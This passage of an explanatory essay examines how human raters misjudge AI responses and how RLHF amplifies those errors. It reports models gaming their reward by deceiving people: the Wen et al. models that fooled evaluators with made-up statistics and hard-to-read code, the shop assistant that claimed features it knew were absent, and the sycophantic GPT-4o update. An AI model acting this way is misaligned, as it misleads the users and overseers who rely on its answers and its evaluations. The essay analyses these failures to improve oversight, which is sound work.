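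A rater who has the official answer only has to check whether the response measures floor area from the centrelines of the walls. Without it, the rater would have to discover that one law sets the rule for the building and another defines floor area this way.

The kappa of 0.88 measures agreement, and if an official answer was wrong, the two researchers may both have accepted the same error. Nobody tested how well they would have done unaided. They had also helped build the benchmark, so they probably knew the regulations better than a crowd worker would.

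GPT-4o graded the responses using the official answers but not the legal documents. It rejected 15% of the responses that the researchers accepted, mostly where the official answer was brief and the response gave more detail. Raters need the documents to check details that a reference answer leaves out, which is a good reason to supply both. However, this comparison doesn't prove that GPT-4o disagreed with the researchers because it lacked the documents.

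Someone has to write the reference answer first. That effort is reasonable for a fixed test, because one expert's answer can be used to grade many models. It is much harder to justify for preference data, where each prompt may appear only once and many have no single correct answer.

### Search and averaging

When nobody has prepared an answer, raters can look for evidence themselves. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) had 200 American crowd workers rate 180 US and Australian political statements that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The workers used a search engine that excluded the fact-checkers' sites, and they had to submit the page they relied on. Hosking and colleagues had only told their workers to check facts online, an instruction that a hurried worker could ignore.

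Workers rated each statement's overall truthfulness and then seven dimensions, including correctness, completeness and neutrality. They spent an average of 85 seconds on overall truthfulness, including the search, and less than ten seconds on each of the other dimensions.

Individual workers barely agreed, with an alpha between 0.02 and 0.08. Yet when the researchers averaged ten workers' ratings of each statement, the averages rose with the fact-checkers' verdicts. A standard formula shows how both can be true. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' scores, the reliability of an average over n raters is

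R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

R is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of n raters. If we treat alpha as ρ, ten workers with an alpha of 0.08 have a reliability (R) of 0.47, and ten with an alpha of 0.02 have an R of 0.17. The averages therefore carried some information, but not enough to settle whether a particular statement was true.

The workers also shared a bias, which averaging their ratings can't remove. They agreed with statements more often than they disagreed, although the researchers had included a balance of true and false ones. They were also unusually persistent. Of the 681 people who started, 355 gave up and 126 failed the quality checks.

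Every worker had the search engine, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) suggests that averaging people's ratings can help a lot even without search. The study used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated the articles' accuracy after reading only the headline and the first sentence or so. Half of the Americans also saw the publisher's name.

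| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One fact-checker with another | 0.62 |
| Average of 8 laypeople who saw the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.58 |
| Average of 12 laypeople who did not see the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.57 |
| Average of 22 laypeople who saw the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.66 |

The table slightly overstates how well the laypeople did relative to the fact-checkers, because it compares the laypeople with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than one fact-checker's rating. Even though the laypeople did no research, the correlation between the 22 of them and a single fact-checker would still be about 0.57, a little below the 0.62 between two fact-checkers.

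The laypeople were more accurate when the right answer was clearer. In a simulation, groups of 26 classified articles as true or not true with 83% accuracy when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and 74% when the fact-checkers had disagreed.

A developer shouldn't expect the same from ratings of AI responses. Headlines often contain clues to their accuracy that many people can recognise, such as an outlandish claim or a disreputable publisher. The grapefruit reply has no such clue, so 22 ordinary raters could be as wrong about it as one. They would need to look the drug up, and neither study measured how much looking things up improves ratings.

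### Citations

Many chatbots now search the web and cite what they find. A citation saves raters the work of finding a source, but it helps them judge a claim only if they read the source.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two unnamed models, nearly all with web search. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers had an LLM judge whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim attached to it.

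The researchers then added the number of each kind of citation to the formula that reward models use to predict choices. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. A one-unit lead on the study's scale would therefore raise an answer's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 57.2% for supporting citations and to 56.7% for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, perhaps because there were too few to detect one.

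Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The similar coefficients fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because answers with many citations may also have been better researched in ways that voters noticed. Some "irrelevant" citations pointed to loosely related pages, or to pages from which the model had drawn an inference, so a voter who opened one might reasonably have found it useful.

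Researchers rating scientific answers behaved differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices from the SciArena collection and 169 from the ResearchQA collection. Raters in both had access to the cited sources. The table shows how much an answer's chance of being chosen changed when its lead on each feature grew by one standard deviation.

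| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

These results don't necessarily contradict Search Arena. Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant when they estimated the effect of the total number of citations, so in their comparison, answers with more citations mostly cited the same sources repeatedly.

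The experts disliked mismatched citations, but a reader can spot those without opening any of the papers, by comparing the numbers in the text with the list at the end. The data don't show whether the experts read the sources. Hou and colleagues say that even experts can judge citations lazily, which is plausible, but they did not measure this.

In another test, four LLM judges could see the reference lists but not the papers. Scrambling the words in the titles, or changing the publication years, made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Rearranging the links so that they no longer matched the titles made the judges only 2 to 4 points less likely to prefer it, although wrong links make sources much harder to check.

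### Explanations

Seeing a model's reasoning gives raters more to check, but also more that might persuade them. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, recruited 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. Each student saw eight problems with only the final answer and eight others with the model's full explanation.

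The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. Each percentage comes from 152 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be chance. The explanations didn't noticeably help these students, but this result doesn't show that explanations harm people's judgment.

The students needed little help. They had passed a test of judging answers to similar problems, and half the answers in the study were correct, so guessing would have scored only 50%. People who can't solve a problem but can follow the steps might get more help from an explanation than these students did, or might be misled more, and this study doesn't show which.

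The researchers define error verifiability as how well an explanation helps a rater tell whether an answer is correct. Their measure, v_bal, uses two sets of verdicts, the first based on the answer alone and the second on the answer with its explanation. They sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the first verdict was right. They then calculate how often the second verdict was right in each group and take the unweighted average of the four rates.

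The equal weights stop a rater from scoring well by trusting a model that is usually correct. A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 in both groups of correct answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5, the same as guessing.

Zhu and colleagues used three small LLMs as raters for the rest of their experiments. With explanations, the LLMs' verdicts matched the students' with a kappa of about 0.50, which is moderate, though the researchers call this high. The table shows how often these LLM raters correctly judged answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The last column shows the results after a stronger model had checked each claim in the explanation and marked the doubtful ones.

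| The answer | The verdict from the answer alone | Right after reading the explanation | Right after reading it with a fact-checker's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.585 | 0.562 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.679 | 0.818 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.293 | 0.509 |
| v_bal | | 0.625 | 0.711 |

After reading the explanation, the LLMs in the third row accepted about a third of the wrong answers they had initially rejected. Persuasive explanations may not be the whole cause, because the researchers let the LLMs reason before the first verdict but not before the second.

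More accurate models did not produce more useful explanations. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest v_bal, mainly because raters caught fewer of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that capable models make their errors look more convincing. The errors may instead be subtler.

Changing the style of an explanation didn't reliably help either. On school arithmetic problems, numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all lowered v_bal. Rewriting the model's least confident answers to sound unsure made little difference, because the model's confidence often didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

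Adding new information worked better. On mathematics problems, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they differed, which raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083. This did not work consistently on factual questions, where a claim can be false without conflicting with anything the model writes. The fact-checker's notes raised v_bal on those questions by 0.026 to 0.086. With the notes, the LLM raters in the table still accepted about half of the wrong answers they had accepted at first.

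### Critiques written by AI

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model based on GPT-4 to write critiques of code, using bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

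A critique of code points to a particular line, so a programmer can check the complaint by reading that line or running the program, instead of searching the whole response for faults. This saves a lot of work, which matters because the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study often missed errors that took a long time to check.

Ordinary raters may benefit less from a critique they can't check. Suppose the objection to the grapefruit reply is that the enzyme takes a day or more to recover. This gives the rater a specific claim to look up, which is an improvement. But a rater who doesn't look it up has two confident statements from two machines and no good way to choose between them. If they simply believe the critic, their rating will reflect the critic's judgment, including any faults it made up. A critique that quotes a drug label and links to it would be much easier to check.

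### Training and smaller units

For *SNAC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), three crowd workers first scored the overall coherence of 100 AI-written summaries of books and films, most over 500 words long. Their agreement was low (alpha = 0.19), even though raters should need no outside help to judge whether a story is coherent.

The researchers then changed the task so that workers read two to four sentences at a time and marked any text that contained one of seven kinds of error. To qualify, workers annotated two summaries, received individual feedback and saw a complete set of expert annotations for comparison. The 11 workers who passed reached an alpha of 0.69 for agreement on whether a short segment contained a coherence error. The experts, who were the researchers themselves, reached 0.90.

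The gain is large, but it can't be credited to training alone, because the researchers also shortened the text, supplied a list of errors and replaced a five-point scale with what was effectively a yes-or-no question. When they compared the marks word by word, agreement still varied greatly between kinds of error.

| What the rater had to notice | Crowd workers' alpha | Experts' alpha |
|---|---|---|
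| A character appears without an introduction | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| The scene changes abruptly | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| The text contradicts itself | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| The text assumes an event or object that it never mentioned | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Some of the disagreement in the last two rows was only about where an error began and ended. Ignoring those differences would raise the crowd's figures to about 0.2. The rest of the disagreement is harder to remove through training, because readers differ in how much background they need. For example, one worker objected that a summary never explained why a man's reputation as a shepherd made it hard for him to find work, but the other two did not object.

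The list of errors also revealed faults that overall scores did not reflect. When workers scored whole summaries, their scores depended more on grammar and repetition than on coherence. Abrupt scene changes, one of the most common faults in the AI summaries, had almost no relationship with the overall score.

Goyal and colleagues kept every error that any of the three workers had marked, instead of taking a majority vote, because workers' marks were usually right but each worker missed many errors. If each worker independently catches 40% of the errors, the three together will catch 78%, while a majority vote will keep only 35%. Keeping every mark suits workers who rarely raise false alarms, but it would have done badly with the crowd workers in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, whose marks were wrong more than half the time.

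Rating smaller units of a response doesn't suit every quality. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated single sentences, but less about relevance.

### Letting raters decline to judge

Most rating forms require an answer, even from people who have no basis for one. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data contain many non-attitudes. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

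The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where someone scored identical responses at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

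These figures describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also classified these cases by their content, counting every inconsistency about generic content as a non-attitude, though some could have been carelessness.

Inconsistent raters can change a collective verdict. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, and the majority's verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The remaining raters judged requests more harshly, which the researchers take as a sign that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency. But someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the pattern may come from the scale, and consistent raters aren't necessarily right.

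A "cannot judge" option would let raters distinguish not knowing from thinking that two responses are equally good. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers, but they didn't test the option on people rating AI responses. It would probably remove some guesses, but it wouldn't catch errors that raters don't suspect, because someone who finds the grapefruit reply convincing has no reason to choose "cannot judge".

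LLMs often answer without enough evidence, even when they have the option to decline. Chae and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that required two legal documents, then gave the models only one. They included "cannot be determined" among the choices and told the models to pick it if the evidence was missing. GPT-4o did so 72% of the time, and four open models 43% to 54% of the time. GPT-4o also declined to answer 13% of the questions when it had both documents, so an LLM judge that behaved the same way would withhold some verdicts it had the evidence to give.

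## What happens when training rewards a quality that raters misjudge?

Even raters with search engines, critiques and the option to decline will misjudge some responses. These errors can grow in training, because training pushes responses towards whatever raises the rating, whereas an error in a survey of finished responses leaves the responses unchanged.

Suppose that a rating depends on how correct and how persuasive a response is:

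rating = 0.3 × correctness + 0.6 × persuasiveness.

The numbers are invented. In a survey, this rating could look like a very good measure of correctness. People who know a subject often write about it persuasively, so suppose that persuasiveness and correctness have equal variance and correlate at 0.8 across the responses. The rating then correlates with correctness at 0.91, although it gives persuasiveness twice the weight. A developer who compared the ratings with an answer key would be reassured. But the correlation is this high only because persuasive responses tend to be correct, and training can make responses more persuasive without making them more correct.

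### Why training buys more persuasiveness than correctness

Let c and p be the amounts by which training raises correctness and persuasiveness above their starting levels. Each change has a cost, which includes the penalty for moving away from the original model. Small changes are cheap and larger ones get steadily more expensive, so the cost is quadratic. Correctness costs more, because the model may have to learn new facts or reason better, while persuasiveness may take only a change of tone. With a coefficient of 4 for correctness and 1 for persuasiveness, training maximises

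0.3c + 0.6p − 4c² − p².

At the maximum, a small increase in either quality raises the rating by exactly as much as it raises the penalty. For correctness this means 0.3 = 8c, so c = 0.0375, and for persuasiveness it means 0.6 = 2p, so p = 0.3. Training therefore produces eight times as much persuasiveness as correctness. A factor of two comes from the raters' weights and a factor of four from the penalties. Even if the raters' weights were swapped, training would still produce twice as much persuasiveness as correctness, because persuasiveness carries a smaller penalty.

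Correctness rises slightly in this example, but it can fall if the two qualities compete. For instance, an honest answer sometimes has to admit doubt, which can make it less persuasive. Adding 2cp to the cost makes it harder to raise both qualities together. The solution is then c = −0.05 and p = 0.35, so the model ends up less correct than it was before training. The rating rises by 0.195, compared with 0.191 in the first version. A developer who saw only the ratings could not tell whether correctness had risen or fallen.

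Some early evidence suggests that training on human ratings makes models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave assertive responses higher scores. They also compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, with several other models. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The models differed in many other ways, so the preference training may not explain the difference.

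### How a small advantage becomes a common behaviour

In practice, training changes how often a model writes each kind of response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF. The trained model writes each response with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(βr),

where r is the reward model's score and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the reward model scores wrong but agreeable replies one point above correct ones, training multiplies the odds of a wrong reply by e^β. The table shows what this does to a model that starts with many such replies and to one that starts with very few.

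| Strength of training (β) | Wrong replies, starting from 10% | Wrong replies, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 69% | 2% |
| 5 | 94% | 13% |

The reward model's error is one point throughout. A model that rarely writes the wrong reply is fairly safe unless training is strong, because training has little to amplify. The table assumes that all replies of one kind get the same score. When scores vary, a few wrong replies with extremely high scores can determine the result under strong training, even if correct replies score higher on average.

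The same process reduces errors when the reward model gives the correct reply a higher score. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, in words such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

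The researchers then had another model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the model agree with the user's mistake more often on the large minority of prompts where the reward model had favoured endorsements, and less often on the rest. The exact share of such prompts might differ for responses that models would write unprompted, because the models had written the scored responses on instruction.

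### Training that made people worse judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

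They started with two small models, Llama 2 7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder 7B for programming, and trained them with three rewards:

- For reading, a general reward model learned from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena.
- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments like those in the experiment.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

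The programming reward was simulated because there were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers imitated this in the simulation. The simulated reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

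Wen and colleagues then had people judge the models' work from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

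| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval did not reflect better answers. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it rose because wrong answers had become more convincing, not more common.

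The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models as with the models before training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and with the trained models they spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors with the trained models, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

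Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, for instance by arguing for one choice and then the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about scientific publishing because of its made-up statistics.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and it was clearly organised and its fault was easy to find.

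As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The reading result is less encouraging than it looks, because the training hadn't rewarded good arguments. The arguments were therefore unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as a rejection. On programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

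The models were small and are now several generations old, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But the three-minute limit isn't unrealistic, since the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study probably spent less than that on a pair of responses.

### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged Wen and colleagues' result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts. They examined the code and found that the reading model had received only the first 482 tokens of each story during training. Using GPT-4o to check, they found that this was not enough to answer the questions in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check it.

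Chandna and colleagues first repeated the original training with the general reward model and got a similar result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell a little. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full text of the story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

Their results don't support their conclusion that the missing information entirely explains why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove the fall. The full story explains most of the gain in accuracy, which is a separate and more useful finding.

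According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since real evaluators can't check long documents either. That limit is reasonable to study, but their paper presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention that the stories had been shortened.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors easier or harder to detect. They also did not retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short and that a 384-token limit on the model's programs may have encouraged dense code.

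The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but good evidence of what can happen when a reward contains almost no information about correctness. A crowd worker who judges the grapefruit reply from its text alone is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the story. But a chatbot in training usually has more information about its subject than a model that has seen only a tenth of the story, so it can more realistically learn to be correct.

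### Satisfying the customer for now

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests misjudged quality more directly. In its simulated shop, customers could see a product's price but had to rely on a shopping assistant to learn its features. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information about the feature. They used an LLM judge to classify the claims Llama 3 8B made as the assistant before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

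| What the assistant knew about the feature | Said the product had it, before RLHF | Said the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Averaged over the three situations, which were equally common, the share of replies that matched the assistant's knowledge fell from 71% to 44%. That knowledge seems to have changed much less than the assistant's tendency to report it, a conclusion the researchers drew by estimating its beliefs from multiple-choice questions.

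Liang and colleagues designed the shop so that honesty would often disappoint the customer, a conflict that is weaker in most chatbot conversations. The shop's products resemble what economists call credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase, except that a buyer here might later discover a missing feature. Feedback given before that discovery rewards the chatbot for promising the feature, whether or not the product has it.

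### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The same kind of problem reached ordinary users on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the model telling someone who claimed to be God that they were "stepping into something very big".

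OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

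Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced designers who spend time talking to each new model, said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

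By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that GPT‑4o was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The users in the trial may have accurately reported that they liked the new version. But as in the experiments on sycophantic advice, their approval was weak evidence of whether the replies were good for them. OpenAI treated that approval as evidence of overall quality in training and in deciding to release the model.

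OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of what would have happened without the thumbs-up data, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings. The testers' success is also a single case, which became known because the release went wrong. The argument for trusting such impressions would be stronger if OpenAI had said how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

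Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this bias because the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone with a mistaken belief may mark down a reply that corrects it, while an independent rater who doesn't share the belief has less reason to. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophantic models for this reason, but they haven't tested it.

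### When training on ratings made models more truthful

The best-known early use of RLHF made a model more truthful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. When a task supplied all the information needed, as summarising does, InstructGPT added made-up content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, according to the paper's introduction, although the improvement was small but significant according to the results section. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA.

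The conditions were unusually favourable to correctness. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It told them to take truthfulness into account, to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and generally to skip items that required expertise they lacked. For summaries and similar tasks, they could compare the response with the source text.

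InstructGPT was trained on answers the contractors had written as well as on ratings. The contractors also judged how often it made things up, so if training had made its fabrications harder for people like them to notice, they would have missed some. That seems unlikely to explain the fall in the fabrication rate from 41% to 21%, because they could check the answers against the supplied text, but it may have made the improvement look larger than it was.

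In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, where people had picked the more helpful or less harmful response. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 25%. They also became better at recognising immoral actions, failing to condemn about 40% of them, down from about 57% before training.

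Most of the loss on TruthfulQA happened in the first stage, when the models imitated the preferred responses, before any algorithm had maximised a reward. The result therefore shows that general preferences can be a poor guide to truth, but it is weak evidence that optimisation worsens the problem. Together with HelpSteer2's mixed results on TruthfulQA, it also shows that training does not automatically raise or lower scores on that test.

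Training seems most likely to improve truthfulness when raters can check the answer and are instructed to count truth in their ratings, and when the model has the information it needs to be correct. The corrected version of Wen and colleagues' reading task gave the model the story it needed to answer correctly, and gave it to the reward model too, and accuracy rose by 23 points. The shopping assistant had the correct information in two of the three situations, but its training rewarded satisfaction rather than truth, and its claims became less reliable.

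Even careful instructions to raters can introduce a bias that training amplifies. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged so much partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

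## How should training discount a quality that raters cannot verify?

A developer who learns that raters overlook false statements about drugs might give their correctness ratings less weight in training. "Discounting" correctness can mean trusting the ratings less or caring less about correctness itself. Poor ratings justify only the first, because a false reply about taking a drug with grapefruit can injure someone who believes it even if no rater notices the error.

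Trusting correctness ratings less is easy to confuse with caring less about correctness, because a typical reward is a weighted sum of scores. If a developer cuts the weight on correctness ratings from 1 to 0.1, errors in those ratings do less damage, but almost all of the reward then comes from qualities such as tone and clarity. A developer who still cares as much about correctness needs either better evidence of it or weaker optimization for the other qualities.

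### How much is a rating worth?

Suppose the average rating from n raters is

rating = a × quality + b × persuasiveness + noise.

Here "quality" is whatever the form asks about, such as clarity or correctness, and the noise comes from the raters' independent errors. Suppose also that quality, persuasiveness and a single rater's noise are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Averaging n raters reduces the variance of the noise to 1/n, so the share of the rating's variance that reflects the quality is

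a² / (a² + b² + 1/n).

This share is also the statistical discount. If the developer rescales the rating so that one point of quality raises it by one point, they can multiply the difference between a response's rescaled rating and the average rescaled rating by the share. The result is the best linear estimate of the difference between the response's quality and the average quality. The values of a and b below are invented.

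| | One rater | Five raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Correctness (a = 0.3, b = 0.6) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Hiring more raters solves the problem for clarity but not for correctness, because persuasiveness is a shared bias.

*Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes the informativeness principle, under which an incentive contract should use any signal that is informative about what the agent did and exclude the rest. By that principle, even a share of 0.14 is useful, so the developer should give the correctness rating a low weight instead of dropping it.

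### Why this discount is too small

A developer has to estimate the discount from existing responses, in which persuasiveness and correctness may be correlated, but training can break that correlation. If the correlation is 0.8 in the existing responses, the squared correlation between the five-rater average and correctness rises from 0.14 to 0.65, and the developer would trust the rating far too much once training had separated the two qualities.

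A discount also doesn't change which quality the rating rewards more. The rescaled correctness rating gives one point for correctness and two for persuasiveness. Multiplying it by 0.14 reduces these to 0.14 and 0.28, so the model still earns twice as much reward for persuasiveness.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well, but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics feared that teachers paid this way would neglect whatever the tests left out.

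In the model, the teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), which the employer can't measure at all. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of task 2 rises as the teacher does more of it. If the tests measure basic skills perfectly, the best bonus for task 1 is

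bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an hour on either task is worth 1. If an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on higher-order thinking, the bonus should be 0.5. If it displaces a full hour, there should be no bonus.

The result depends on whether the tasks compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that tasks are usually called substitutes when effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements when it makes effort on the other easier. For complements, C₁₂ is negative, so the bonus should be higher than the value of the measured task alone.

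Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, and the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed makes the builder abandon care. The best contract then pays a fixed wage, provided the builder will do some work without a bonus.

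Medical advice can resemble the builder's job, because a friendly, clear reply about grapefruit is worth little to the man if it is false. On this argument, a developer who cannot measure correctness well should discount the correctness ratings and also train less hard on tone and clarity.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the idea to a self-driving car. Designers can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is difficult.

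The analogy has limits, since a model doesn't tire or have a working day to divide up. The qualities of its responses still compete, because a response has limited room, training penalizes large changes to the model, and an honest answer is sometimes less pleasing. But qualities can also improve together. Better reasoning, for example, may make an answer both clearer and more accurate. Developers can't tell from economic theory which of these will happen.

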